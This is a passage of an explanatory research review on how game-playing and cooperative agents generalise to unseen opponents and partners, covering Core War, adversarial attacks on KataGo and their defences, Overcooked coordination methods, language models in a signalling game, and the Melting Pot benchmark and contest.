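| Evolved warriors | Human warriors in the test | Defeated | Defeated or tied |
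|---|---|---|---|
| One warrior written by the model without evolution, on average | 294 | 1.7% | – |
| One warrior evolved against a fixed opponent, on average | 294 | – | 27.9% |
| All 294 of these evolved warriors together | 294 | 89.1% | 96.3% |
| One strong warrior from the full loop | 317 | 80.1% | 84.5% |

The 27.9% is close to a true held-out result, because each evolved warrior had trained against only one of the 294 opponents. Kumar and colleagues conclude that these warriors are brittle and probably overfitted to that opponent. Still, training against one opponent seems to have helped against others, because a warrior taken directly from the model, without this training, defeated only 1.7% of the opponents (excluding ties).

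The 89.1% is not a held-out result, because it counts a human warrior as defeated if at least one of the 294 evolved warriors beats it, and one of those trained against it. A fairer figure would exclude that warrior each time. It might not be much lower, since human warriors lose to or tie with an average of 27.9% of the 294, or about 82. But there could still be some human warriors that only the warrior trained against them can beat. Reaching 89.1% also requires someone to pick the right warrior for each opponent, as with the top-five teams of Chong and colleagues.

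The full loop started from 96 different human warriors. Kumar and colleagues tested the winners of its rounds one-on-one against 317 human warriors, and winners from later rounds defeated or tied a larger share of them on average. The later winners had trained almost entirely against other evolved warriors, so this improvement carried over to opponents from a different source.

The strong warrior in the table defeated 254 of the 317 and tied with 14 more. Kumar and colleagues chose it as an example of good performance, so it isn't typical, and its score probably overstates its ability a little. But the overstatement can't explain the gap between 84.5% and 27.9%. If the 317 were random draws, Hoeffding's inequality would put the error below 14 percentage points with 95% confidence, even for the best of 5,000 candidates.

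It is less clear how much of the rise is due to the growing list. Kumar and colleagues varied how many past winners each new warrior had to face, and performance against the human warriors improved at every setting, including when the only opponent was the previous winner. Each round also started from the earlier winners, so later warriors came from a much longer search than the ones evolved against a fixed opponent. A run with the same total amount of search against one fixed opponent would separate the two effects.

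The longer list did reduce cycles, in which warrior A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. They fell by 77% when each new warrior faced up to ten past winners instead of one. A new warrior that faces only the latest winner can beat it with a method that an earlier winner would have defeated.

These results seem to differ from those of Chong and colleagues, whose coevolved IPD strategies got worse against outside opponents. A likely reason is that Core War warriors have to survive attacks in every round, so their defences stay in use. Some good methods in Core War also depend little on the opponent. The best warriors tended to start many processes, all of which an opponent has to stop to win.

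Some of the human warriors used in the test may have been in the language model's training data, because they came from public code repositories. That exposure can't have helped much by itself, since the model's warriors managed only 1.7% without evolution.

### An opponent trained to beat KataGo

The programmers who wrote warriors by hand were not trying to beat the evolved ones. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) studies attackers trained specifically to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. In Go, two players take turns placing stones, capture each other's stones by surrounding them, and try to control more of the board than the opponent.

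KataGo learned by playing against itself. A neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search then looks ahead from the most promising moves. KataGo plays better when it examines more positions, called visits, per move. Wang and colleagues estimate that at 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans.

The attacker could play only legal moves and couldn't see the weights of KataGo's network, but it could run the network on any position. KataGo didn't change during the attack. Anyone who can run a copy of a program has at least this much access to it.

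The attacker trained by playing KataGo and learned only from its own moves, so that it would exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It began with early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it started to win.

The first attacker beat KataGo in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. Training the attacker took 0.13% as much computing power as training KataGo. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing while the result could still change, and trained an attacker against this version.

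The new attacker found a more serious weakness. It gets KataGo to build a large group of stones that loops back on itself, then surrounds and captures the group before KataGo responds to the threat. This "cyclic" attack won all 1,048 games against the modified KataGo without search, and 95.7% at 4,096 visits. Against the unmodified version, it won more than 97% of games at superhuman settings and 72% when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. Training the attacker took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

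The attackers beat KataGo but lose even to amateurs, who lose to professionals, who lose to KataGo. Go is therefore intransitive even at a level of play where, as Wang and colleagues note, earlier research suggested it should be mostly transitive. A round robin among ordinary Go players would rank the attacker near the bottom and would not reveal KataGo's weakness.

### Exploitability and why an average doesn't limit it

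Exploitability measures how badly a strategy does against its best response. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, let v be the result that a perfect player can guarantee. If u(i, j) is strategy i's expected result against opponent j, then i's exploitability is

E(i) = v − min_j u(i, j),

where the minimum covers every possible opponent, not just those in a pool. Counting a win as 1 and a loss as 0, and letting the players swap sides, v is one half. A strategy with an exploitability of 0 never does worse than even on average, and one with an exploitability of 0.5 loses every game to some opponent.

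Nobody can calculate exploitability exactly for a game as large as Go. A successful attack gives a lower bound, because the best response must do at least as well as the attacker. A 97% win rate against KataGo means an exploitability of at least 0.47. A failed attack doesn't give an upper bound, because a better attacker might succeed.

A high average over a pool gives very little information about exploitability. Suppose an agent wins a share S of its games against a pool in which opponent j has weight w_j. Even if it wins every game against everyone else, S can be no more than (1 − w_j) + w_j u(i, j). Rearranging gives

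u(i, j) ≥ 1 − (1 − S)/w_j.

An agent that averages a 99% win rate against 20 equally weighted opponents must win at least 80% of its games against each of them. In an equally weighted pool of 1,000, an agent could average 99.9% while losing every game to one opponent. For an opponent outside the pool, w_j is 0, so the average sets no lower limit on the agent's win rate. Enlarging the pool makes the average a more reliable measure of average performance, but it also reduces each opponent's influence on it.

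The two-player card game Legends of Code and Magic shows the same gap between average strength and exploitability. In *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026), agents that were closely matched against each other differed by 28 percentage points against opponents trained to exploit them. Only one attacker was trained against each agent, so the exact difference is uncertain. An attacker may have done badly because the agent was hard to exploit or because the attacker's training went badly.

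A strategy with low exploitability doesn't necessarily play well against ordinary opponents. In rock-paper-scissors, choosing at random has an exploitability of 0, but it only breaks even against someone who always plays rock. Minimizing exploitability is also a less useful goal in the IPD, where preparing only for the worst case leads to constant defection.

### Three defences and the attackers that beat them

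KataGo's developers and other researchers have tried to remove the weakness. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences by training new attackers against each one, which is a much harder test than replaying the original attack.

KataGo's developers added examples of the attack to its training. From December 2022, 0.08% of its practice games started from hand-written positions with cyclic groups, and the share later grew to a few tenths of a percent. The resulting program never lost to the original attacker. But Tseng and colleagues retrained that attacker against this version and raised its win rate to 92%, using 8% of the computing power used for the defence.

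They also found a new weakness that doesn't involve cyclic groups. In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones in a line of play that depends on capturing one back. A rule against repeating earlier board positions forbids the recapture, and a group of the attacker's stones that had seemed dead survives.

For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to beat it. In each round KataGo played 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. Its training data still included games from all earlier rounds, so the method was close to training against a growing list of past winners.

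The third defence used a different type of neural network. KataGo's network was convolutional, so it processed the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods. KataGo's developer had suggested that this might explain why it misjudged large loops. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a new Go program based on a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. They estimate that it plays at the level of top human players with 32,768 visits.

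The table shows how the defended programs did against newly trained attackers. The 27% figure comes from the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*.

| Defence | New attacker | Visits used by the defended program | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added positions, December 2023 | Gift attack | 512 | 91% |
| Added positions, December 2023 | Retrained cyclic attack | 4,096 | 65% |
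| Added positions, December 2023 | Same attacker | 65,536 | 27% |
| Added positions, May 2024 | Another retrained cyclic attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Next attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Attacker trained outside the series | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Same attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained cyclic attack | 65,536 | 78% |

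After nine rounds of defensive training, the final KataGo lost only a few percent of its games to the attackers it had trained against, when it used enough search. Its defences didn't carry over reliably to new attackers, even though a human would see the new attackers' cyclic groups as minor variations on the old ones.

The defence still gave some protection. The attacker trained outside the series won 81% of games when KataGo used 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, and more training didn't help it much. The original cyclic attack, in contrast, had quickly learned to beat the undefended KataGo at higher search levels. The 4% result isn't enough to show that the defence worked against other attackers, because the next attacker in the series won 42% of games even when KataGo used sixteen times as many visits as the 4,096 in that test.

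During the nine rounds, three intermediate versions of KataGo seemed robust because the attackers trained against them did badly. The final attacker beat all three, even when they searched deeply, so Tseng and colleagues think the earlier attackers had got stuck in training.

The growing list seems to have worked better in Core War than in Go mainly because the test was different. The human-written warriors were not designed to beat the evolved ones, and Kumar and colleagues didn't report training a fresh attacker against their best warrior. Such an attacker might succeed, since each round of the loop is meant to find a warrior that beats the previous winners. The Go list was also short and narrow, with nine attackers that all used cyclic groups, most of them trained from the one before.

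Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computing power, but finding new attacks took 18 times as much as the defence. They suggest two ideas that they didn't test. Faster ways of generating varied attackers might eventually make the defence work, and training methods that maintain a population of strategies might find such weaknesses without outside help.

The transformer also lost, so convolutional networks are unlikely to be the main cause of the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, which gives an agent only one kind of opponent and may leave it little reason to explore unusual positions. KataGo played an enormous number of training games, but nearly all of them were against an opponent with the same weaknesses.

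### The position in 2026

KataGo's creator, David Wu, said the problem is still unsolved from a research point of view in *David Wu on Building KataGo*, a March 2026 interview with Go Magic. He said that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, because it has trained on many more examples. But loops, surrounding groups and capturing races can combine in too many ways for training to cover them all, and KataGo still misjudges some.

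AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* reports that KataGo has since released a transformer-based design that is significantly stronger at about the same speed. There seems to be no published attack on these networks yet. The results of Tseng and colleagues are a reason not to assume that the new design is safe, although their program was different and weaker.

### When ordinary opponents are the ones that matter

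Most agents, however, will probably never meet an opponent trained to beat them. KataGo's users mostly want to analyse games or play against a strong opponent, and cyclic groups are very rare in normal play, so its average strength is a good guide to how well it will serve them. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) reports that Shin Jinseo, the world's top professional, received a two-stone handicap and extra time to make his 2026 match against KataGo roughly even. A measure of exploitability alone would have been a poor guide to the handicap he needed.

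The reply is strongest when nobody gains much from making the agent fail, and when failures do little harm and are easy to notice. It is also stronger if outsiders can't practise against the agent, or if its owner updates it quickly after a loss. Wang and colleagues assumed that the opponent stayed fixed while they trained against it, and an agent that keeps changing would be harder to attack this way.

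The computing needed to find an attack offers limited protection, because people can reuse the attack once it is known. The cyclic attacker needed about 2,000 days of computing on a single V100, a graphics processor often used for AI training, which is far more than a casual opponent would use. But once Wang and colleagues had found the attack, human experts could learn it and beat KataGo without a computer's help. After the weakness was published, ordinary online players came up with further versions of the cyclic positions, some of which KataGo's developers added to its training.

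Keeping an agent private doesn't fully protect it either, because attacks can transfer. Wang and colleagues' cyclic attacker beat other superhuman Go programs that it had never trained against. Without retraining, it also won 2.5% of its games against the new transformer program at 512 visits. An attacker who can keep trying needs only one success, and if each game is independent, a 2.5% chance of winning gives a 92% chance of at least one win in 100 games.

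## Unseen partners in Overcooked

Agents also fail with new players in cooperative games, where nobody has a reason to exploit their mistakes the way an attacker exploits KataGo's. Overcooked is a video game in which cooks share a kitchen and a score, and researchers use a simplified two-player version to study how well agents work with new partners. An agent that generalises badly blocks its partner or waits for help that doesn't come, which lowers their shared score.

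Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, explain why unexpected moves do more damage in cooperative games like Overcooked. An agent can safely plan for the other player's best move in chess or Go, but not with a partner who may make mistakes. In their example, an agent that plans this way expects 8 points and gets 1.

### How self-play produces private conventions

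Suppose Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. Alice can only press one of two buttons, and Bob sees which one she pressed. They get 10 points if he is right and lose 10 if he is wrong. Two pairs train separately. Pair 1 learns that the left button means "cat", and pair 2 learns that it means "dog".

| | Bob from pair 1 | Bob from pair 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Alice from pair 1 | 10 | −10 |
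| Alice from pair 2 | −10 | 10 |

Agents score perfectly with the partner they trained with but always fail with a partner who learned the other convention. Nothing in the game favours either convention, but once a pair has settled on one, neither player gains by switching alone. If half of all pairs learn each convention, the average score is 10 in self-play, where agents play with their training partners, and 0 in cross-play, where they play with agents that trained separately.

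Now suppose Alice can also give up 5 points to show Bob the animal. She then scores 5 overall with any sensible partner. If a new partner shares her convention with probability q, pressing a button scores 20q − 10 on average, so she should show the animal unless q is above 75%. She never learns this in self-play, because her training partner always shares her convention.

### Self-play agents paired with people

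In the version of Overcooked that Carroll and colleagues built, players put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and serve it on a dish for 20 points. The game has five small kitchens. In one of them, Coordination Ring, the players walk around a central counter and collide if they go in opposite directions.

For each kitchen, Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games between people. They trained one model to imitate the players in half of the games and another to imitate the players in the other half. They then trained an agent with the first model as its partner and kept the second for testing. They also trained agents by self-play and in populations of three that learned together. Both kinds did very well with their training partners, but with the second model they did much worse than the agent trained with the first.

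Sixty people then played, each with one type of agent. The agent trained with the human model scored higher than the others in three kitchens and about the same as the best of them in two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant, but the analysis left out 41 games that were incomplete or in which people didn't seem to be cooperating. With those games included, its lead over the self-play agent narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06).

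Some failures came from rigid habits. In one kitchen, the self-play agent used only the top pot. It waited for its human partner to deliver the soup from that pot while the human was filling the other one.

### Other-Play and the card game Hanabi

One remedy is to stop agents from relying on arbitrary choices. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a game in which two strangers each pick one of ten levers and score only if they pick the same one. A match on any of the first nine levers scores 1 point, and a match on the tenth scores 0.9. Strangers who each choose one of the nine at random match a ninth of the time and average 0.11 points. They do much better by choosing the tenth, because it is the only lever they can both single out.

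Other-Play trains an agent with a copy of itself that sees a randomly relabelled version of the game. Self-play maximises J(π₁, π₂), the score when the two players use strategies π₁ and π₂. Other-Play maximises the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over all relabellings φ that leave the game unchanged. In the cat-and-dog example, φ swaps the copy's buttons half the time, so the buttons convey nothing and the agent learns to show the animal.

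Hu and colleagues tested this in Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. Players can't see their own cards, so they give each other hints. Other-Play relabelled the card colours. Each row below covers 12 separately trained agents.

| Training | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play, plus predicting which cards are playable | 24.09 | 17.65 |
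| Other-Play, plus the same prediction task | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play scores are almost identical, so they can't be used to predict the differences in cross-play. The prediction task alone raised cross-play scores slightly more than Other-Play alone did, without adding new partners. Hu and colleagues also trained a population of agents, but its cross-play scores stayed low.

Twenty people from a board game club averaged 15.75 points with an Other-Play agent and 9.15 with an earlier self-play agent. The self-play agent had averaged 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their random seed, the number that determines a run's random choices. Cross-play between agents trained by the same method can therefore be a much easier test than playing with people.

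Other-Play also requires the designer to know which relabellings leave the game unchanged. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) shows that a game can have several equally good Other-Play solutions, so agents also need a shared rule for choosing between them.

### Half-trained partners

Carroll and colleagues used populations whose members learned together, which encouraged similar play. Strouse, McKee and colleagues instead trained 32 agents separately by self-play in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021). They saved a copy of each agent before training, when it reached half its final score, and at the end. They then trained a new agent with all 96 saved copies, which stayed fixed. They called this method Fictitious Co-Play.

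The table shows the average number of soups delivered per game across five kitchens. Removing the earlier versions left only fully trained partners. "Varied networks" means that the partners' neural networks also differed in size and in whether they had memory.

| Training partners | With a model of human play | With varied self-play agents | With untrained agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three versions | 10.6 | 11.2 | 8.6 |
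| Fully trained only | 4.7 | 6.9 | 1.0 |
| All three versions, varied networks | 9.9 | 11.1 | 8.4 |
| Fully trained only, varied networks | 7.0 | 8.6 | 3.2 |

Including unskilled and half-trained partners in training more than doubled the score with the human model. Varying the networks helped only when these partners were missing. The human model is the best test of the three, because the other two groups of test partners closely resemble partners in the full training pool.

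In a study with 114 people, Fictitious Co-Play scored higher than agents trained through self-play, in a population that learned together, or with a human model. People also preferred it as a partner. Leaving out the earlier versions of its training partners significantly lowered its score with people too.

Adding weaker versions of the 32 fully trained partners made a large difference, even though those 32 should already have included many different conventions. One possible reason is that weak partners leave objects in odd places and stand in the way, so the agent learns to cope with unusual situations.

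### New partners or new situations?

Carroll and colleagues had considered a similar explanation for their own results in 2019. The human model might have helped because its erratic behavior exposed the agent to more situations, rather than because it resembled people. They thought this unlikely, but suggested testing it by training one agent on many kitchens.

Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, show how the two problems can look the same. In their version of the animal game, Alice has many buttons, and each one lights an odd-numbered bulb for one animal and an even-numbered bulb for the other, so Bob can work out the answer whichever button she presses. But if Alice always pressed the same button in training, Bob may fail when a new Alice presses another, because he hasn't seen those bulbs. The two Alices' conventions don't conflict. When Gessler and colleagues trained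 Bob with an Alice who pressed buttons at random, he scored perfectly with every partner.

They then tested agents in the five original kitchens. Ten agents trained by ordinary self-play. Another ten also trained only with themselves, but started their practice games from unfamiliar situations that had arisen when mismatched agents played together.

| Kitchen | Ordinary: self-play | Ordinary: cross-play | Added situations: self-play | Added situations: cross-play |
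|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Two kitchens had almost no gap to begin with. In the other three, cross-play improved greatly without any new training partners. Gessler and colleagues conclude that Overcooked mainly tests whether agents can handle unfamiliar situations and is unsuitable for measuring coordination with new partners. The evidence is strongest in Forced Coordination, where the gap almost disappeared. About 60% of the gap remained in Coordination Ring and about 40% in Counter Circuit. Conflicting conventions, such as which way to walk around the counter, could explain some of the remaining gap.

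When a robot stops working because a plate is in an odd place, its designer needs to know which problem caused the failure, even though its user won't care. This is because practicing in more situations can't help an agent predict which of two arbitrary signals a stranger will use.

Gessler and colleagues therefore designed new kitchens in which players see only part of the room and often need to tell each other which recipe to cook. Delivering the wrong dish costs points. In the Grounded kitchens, a player can pay to reveal the recipe. In the Test-Time kitchens, the players learn only whether a delivery was correct. In the Demo kitchens, one player can show the recipe by starting to cook it. Self-play agents averaged between about 145 and 194 with their own partners, but cross-play scores were much lower:

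| Kitchen | Self-play | Added situations | Other-Play | Fictitious Co-Play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded, simple | −55 | −17 | 4 | 46 |
| Grounded, ring | −12 | −16 | −9 | 6 |
| Test-Time, simple | −81 | −55 | −3 | 6 |
| Test-Time, wide | −30 | −12 | −11 | 23 |
| Demo, simple | 36 | 112 | 47 | 1 |
| Demo, wide | 40 | 60 | 62 | 13 |

Fictitious Co-Play had the best average score in the first four kitchens and the worst in the last two. Training with varied partners seems to have helped most where players had to agree on signals. However, scores differed widely between pairs, and even the best were poor. Gessler and colleagues used a fairly small partner population, so a larger one might give better results.

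Researchers haven't abandoned the original kitchens. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) still uses all five.

### Many kitchens, one partner

Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, ran much the same experiment that Carroll and colleagues had suggested. They trained agents by self-play in randomly generated kitchens, with about 10^17 possible layouts, and left out the original five. In those five kitchens, the agents still did better in cross-play than Fictitious Co-Play agents that had trained there. In 100 other new kitchens, the Fictitious Co-Play agents scored zero, but this is little evidence about partners because each of those agents had trained in only one kitchen.

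In a study with 80 people, cross-environment agents again outscored Fictitious Co-Play but scored lower than E3T, which trains an agent in one kitchen with a partner whose actions are partly random. People still rated the cross-environment agents as better partners and collided with them less often.

Varying the kitchen probably helps because a routine such as "go to the third square and pick something up" stops working when the objects move. But changing the layout can't break a convention that works in every layout. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, found such a case in a task where two agents earn points by going to the same one of two goals. Agents trained by self-play with many goal positions did well in new positions with familiar partners, but scored worse with new partners. A rule such as "always go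 to the higher goal" would explain this, because it works wherever the goals are, as long as both agents follow it.

Jha and colleagues also tried varying both the partners and the kitchens during training. When they added E3T's partly random partners to cross-environment training, the cross-play score in the original kitchens fell from 130.5 to 28.2. They suspect that the combination needs larger networks and longer training.

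Zhang and colleagues first trained partners across many kitchens, then trained a new agent with saved versions of them. The new agent also learned to predict what would happen next, which requires anticipating its partner. With new partners in new goal positions, it scored about twice as much as an agent trained on varied positions alone. In Overcooked, 73 people scored higher with it than with agents from five other methods, including cross-environment training and Fictitious Co-Play. Removing the prediction task clearly lowered cross-play scores, so the varied partners don't account for all of the improvement.

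The most varied pool of partners also did not produce the best agent. Zhang and colleagues measured how differently the partners in each pool behaved in the same situations. Their own pool scored 0.299, slightly below Fictitious Co-Play's 0.309, while the pool from a method designed to produce different conventions scored 0.429. But they measured this only in the original five kitchens, so the figures leave out any variety that appears in other kitchens.

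### Choosing the test partners

A developer who tests an agent with partners made the same way as its training partners may learn only that it can work with partners of that kind. Models of human play are more independent test partners, but they are incomplete. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) compared how people and the models imitating them divided the cooking and delivering, and found that the models didn't cover the full range of human play.

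*ZSC-Eval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) creates test partners by adding rewards or penalties for particular actions, such as picking up onions, to the ordinary game score. It also trains an approximate best response to each candidate and chooses partners whose best responses differ as much as possible. Two partners can behave very differently and still call for the same behaviour from the agent, in which case the second adds little to the test.

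To measure variety, they describe each best response by a vector θ_i, based on how often various events occur, and calculate the determinant of the matrix with entries θ_i · θ_j. For two vectors of length 1 whose dot product is c, the determinant is 1 − c², which is 0 if the best responses are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues also compare the agent's score with the score of the best response to the same partner. An agent that gets 60 points with a clumsy partner may have done very well if the best response gets only 65. They report that their method's results were consistent with tests on people. The method depends on a designer's list of actions to reward, so it could miss habits that the designer didn't think of.

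### Language models as partners

Language models are trained on text about many kinds of people and situations, but they can still choose conflicting conventions. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested them on a version of the cat-and-dog game in which Alice can turn a light on or off as a signal, or give up 5 points to show Bob the animal. Gemini 3 Pro used "light on" for a cat. In one game, GPT-5.2 played Bob, interpreted "light on" as the natural signal for a dog, and guessed wrong. Pairs of different models averaged well below the 5 points that Alice could have secured by showing Bob the animal.

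Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, did choose the safe option. More reasoning made some models more likely to show the animal and others less likely. Newer models weren't consistently better, since GPT-5.6 Sol showed the animal far less often than GPT-5.2.

Telling models that their partner was an identical copy didn't solve the problem. GPT-5.2 went from showing the animal about 75% of the time to about 5%. Instead, it turned the light on no matter which animal it saw, so the light gave its partner no information.

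Giving both players the same written principles for coordinating with strangers did help. The models then consistently chose the safe option and earned 5 points. This approach requires advance agreement on general principles, but not on what each signal means. A partner whose developer hasn't adopted those principles may still guess that the light means a dog.

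## Melting Pot and the Concordia contest: benchmarks with held-back co-players

Researchers who work on Overcooked have mostly chosen their own test partners, which makes their results hard to compare. DeepMind's Melting Pot benchmark instead has everyone test against the same co-players, and nobody may train with them. The Concordia contest later applied the same idea to agents built on language models.

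### How Melting Pot works

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) builds each test, called a scenario, from a substrate and a background population. The substrate is the game world, with its map, objects and rules. The background population is a set of ready-made bots. Developers can train their agents on the substrate for as long as they like, but only with their own players. In the test, some of these agents, called focal agents, share the world with bots they did not encounter in training.

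The score is the average number of points the focal agents earn, and the bots' points don't count. Each focal player is drawn independently at random from the agents the developer submits, so the developer can't assign agents to particular jobs. If the developer submits one specialist for each task, a scenario may get three copies of the same specialist and none of the others.

The focal agents outnumber the bots in resident scenarios and are the minority in visitor scenarios. Leibo and colleagues explain the need for both with the example of a self-driving car maker, which doesn't know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic. They also test groups in which every player is a copy of the same focal agent. In one substrate, where players carry molecules to keep chemical reactions going, one algorithm's agents did well in training and in the other scenarios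 but badly with copies of themselves. Some had specialised in part of the work and relied on other players to do the rest.

The 2021 version had 21 substrates and about 85 scenarios. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded it to more than 50 substrates and 250 scenarios. The designers could make so many because they trained bots by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by rewards) instead of programming most of their behaviour by hand. They chose rewards that would produce the behaviour they wanted. For more complicated behaviour, they trained several simple skills and wrote a short program to switch between them. They then watched each candidate bot play 10 to 30 games and rejected those that didn't behave as intended.

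Leibo and colleagues note that competitions like Axelrod's also test generalisation, because each entrant plays against other researchers' entries. But Axelrod's pool depended on who happened to enter, whereas Melting Pot's designers choose the co-players and how much each kind counts.

### One game with different co-players

In the substrate Clean Up, seven players earn a point for every apple they eat. The apples grow in an orchard, but pollution builds up steadily in a nearby river, and above a certain level no apples grow at all. To clean the river, a player has to leave the orchard, so each player would rather eat while the others clean. Players see only a small area around themselves, and they can fire a beam that removes another player for 50 time steps.

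In one scenario, four focal agents play with three bots that eat apples and never clean. If the focal agents also stop cleaning, the apples run out for everyone. If only one of them cleans, the other six players eat the resulting apples. Agapiou and colleagues suggest that all four should clean at the same time, so that apples grow faster than the three bots can eat them and some are left when the cleaners return. The scenario tests whether agents that learned to share the cleaning keep doing so when three of the seven players never clean.

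For comparison, Agapiou and colleagues trained agents directly in each test scenario to earn as many points as possible for themselves. Even these agents did no better in this scenario than an agent that chose its actions at random. Leibo and colleagues had seen similar failures in Clean Up and attributed them to the selfish goal, since no agent does well in that game unless several clean.

Other Clean Up scenarios call for different behaviour:

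| Focal agents | Bots | What the bots do | What works for the focal agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | Only eat | Do all the cleaning, preferably together |
| 3 | 4 | Spend much of their time cleaning, whatever the others do | Only eat |
| 3 | 4 | Alternate between 200 steps of cleaning and 200 of eating | Clean while the bots eat |
| 6 | 1 | Cleans whenever at least two others are cleaning | Have at least two agents clean some of the time |

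No fixed habit works in all four. Agents that only eat do as well as possible with the bots in the second row and very badly with those in the first. But an agent can watch the others and adjust, and a poor start doesn't ruin the whole game the way it did against opponents A and B in the first section.

Melting Pot is meant to test agents on new co-players in a familiar world. It is hard to separate the two completely, because new co-players can also change the world. Bots that never clean may leave the river dirtier than it ever was in training, so an agent might fail because the river is unfamiliar and not because it misjudged the bots. Gessler and colleagues found a similar problem in Overcooked.

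### High training scores, low test scores

Leibo and colleagues tested three learning algorithms, training one version of each to maximise the agent's own points and a "prosocial" version to maximise the group's average. The most informative results came from games such as Stag Hunt, where two players who both choose "stag" get 4 points each. A player who chooses "hare" always gets 2, and one who chooses "stag" alone gets nothing.

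In Stag Hunt, the prosocial versions of two algorithms did about as well in training as the selfish versions, but with unfamiliar bots the prosocial versions scored much closer to random play. Leibo and colleagues explain that everyone the prosocial agents met in training cooperated, so they learned only to cooperate, and defectors could then exploit them. Darwen and Yao's naive cooperators had the same weakness.

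Selfish training did better on average across the benchmark, but in Clean Up only prosocial agents learned to do significantly better than random play. An agent that does well throughout Melting Pot would have to adjust how selfish it is depending on its co-players.

Melting Pot's scores need careful interpretation. The designers rescale the points in each scenario so that the worst agent gets 0 and the best gets 1. The worst is usually the random agent, and the best is usually one trained directly on the scenario. In the Coins substrate, random play loses so many points that every trained agent gets a high score, although Agapiou and colleagues found that none had learned to cooperate. In one scenario based on Overcooked, the random agent beat all the trained ones because it stayed out of the competent bots' way.

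The order of the three algorithms also changed between versions. V-MPO fell from first in 2021 to second in 2022, and the algorithm that had been last came first. Agapiou and colleagues think the new winner rose mainly because they had added a component that rescales rewards, which V-MPO already had, so the change isn't good evidence that new co-players affected the ranking.

### The 2023 contest

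*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes a public contest that the designers and several other groups ran in 2023. The contest used four substrates and had three phases.

| Phase | Scenarios | What teams could learn | Teams | Teams above the best earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 22 public ones | Scores, plus the bots' code | 73 | 8 |
| Practice | 12 held-back ones | Scores only, for ten days | 23 | 8 |
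| Final | 51 held-back ones, including the 12 | Nothing until the end | 23 | 8 |

The count of eight in every phase doesn't show that success on the public scenarios carried over to the held-back ones, because Trivedi and colleagues don't publish the rankings from the first two phases, and the eight could be different teams each time. The test was also mild. The organisers drew the held-back scenarios for the final from the same distribution as the public ones, and said afterwards that the two sets were probably more alike than they had expected.

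The winning team, Marlshmallows, wrote separate rules for each substrate by hand, without any training, and improved them by watching how they performed. In Clean Up, its agents start by lining up along the west wall. At step 35, the two closest to the water become cleaners and the others in the line eat apples. A cleaner leaves to eat if it sees enough other players in the river.

The agents also use the line to tell which players are on their side. In Territory: Rooms, where players paint walls to claim them and can permanently remove each other from the game, the team's agents begin with a fixed sequence of turns and beam shots. They treat any neighbour that doesn't perform the sequence as a bot and later try to attack it. TF1 and TF2, the machines that Knight, Harper and colleagues trained to take over populations, used a similar signal.

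Trivedi and colleagues found that high-scoring teams often left the bots with few points. In one game, two focal agents killed the only bot and then shared the territory. The organisers describe this as overfitting to the contest's objective, which counted only the focal agents' points. This differs from overfitting to the pool, because the trick works against any co-player who doesn't know the signal. The winning agents may well have generalised to new bots, but they didn't show the cooperation the organisers had hoped to encourage. Leibo and colleagues had proposed also measuring the bots' points for this sort of reason, but the contest didn't use them in its ranking.

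The average score also hid uneven results, because the top two teams did very well in a few substrates and very badly in others. The organisers concluded that they should have ranked teams on each substrate separately, used several measures of social welfare and made the scenarios more varied.

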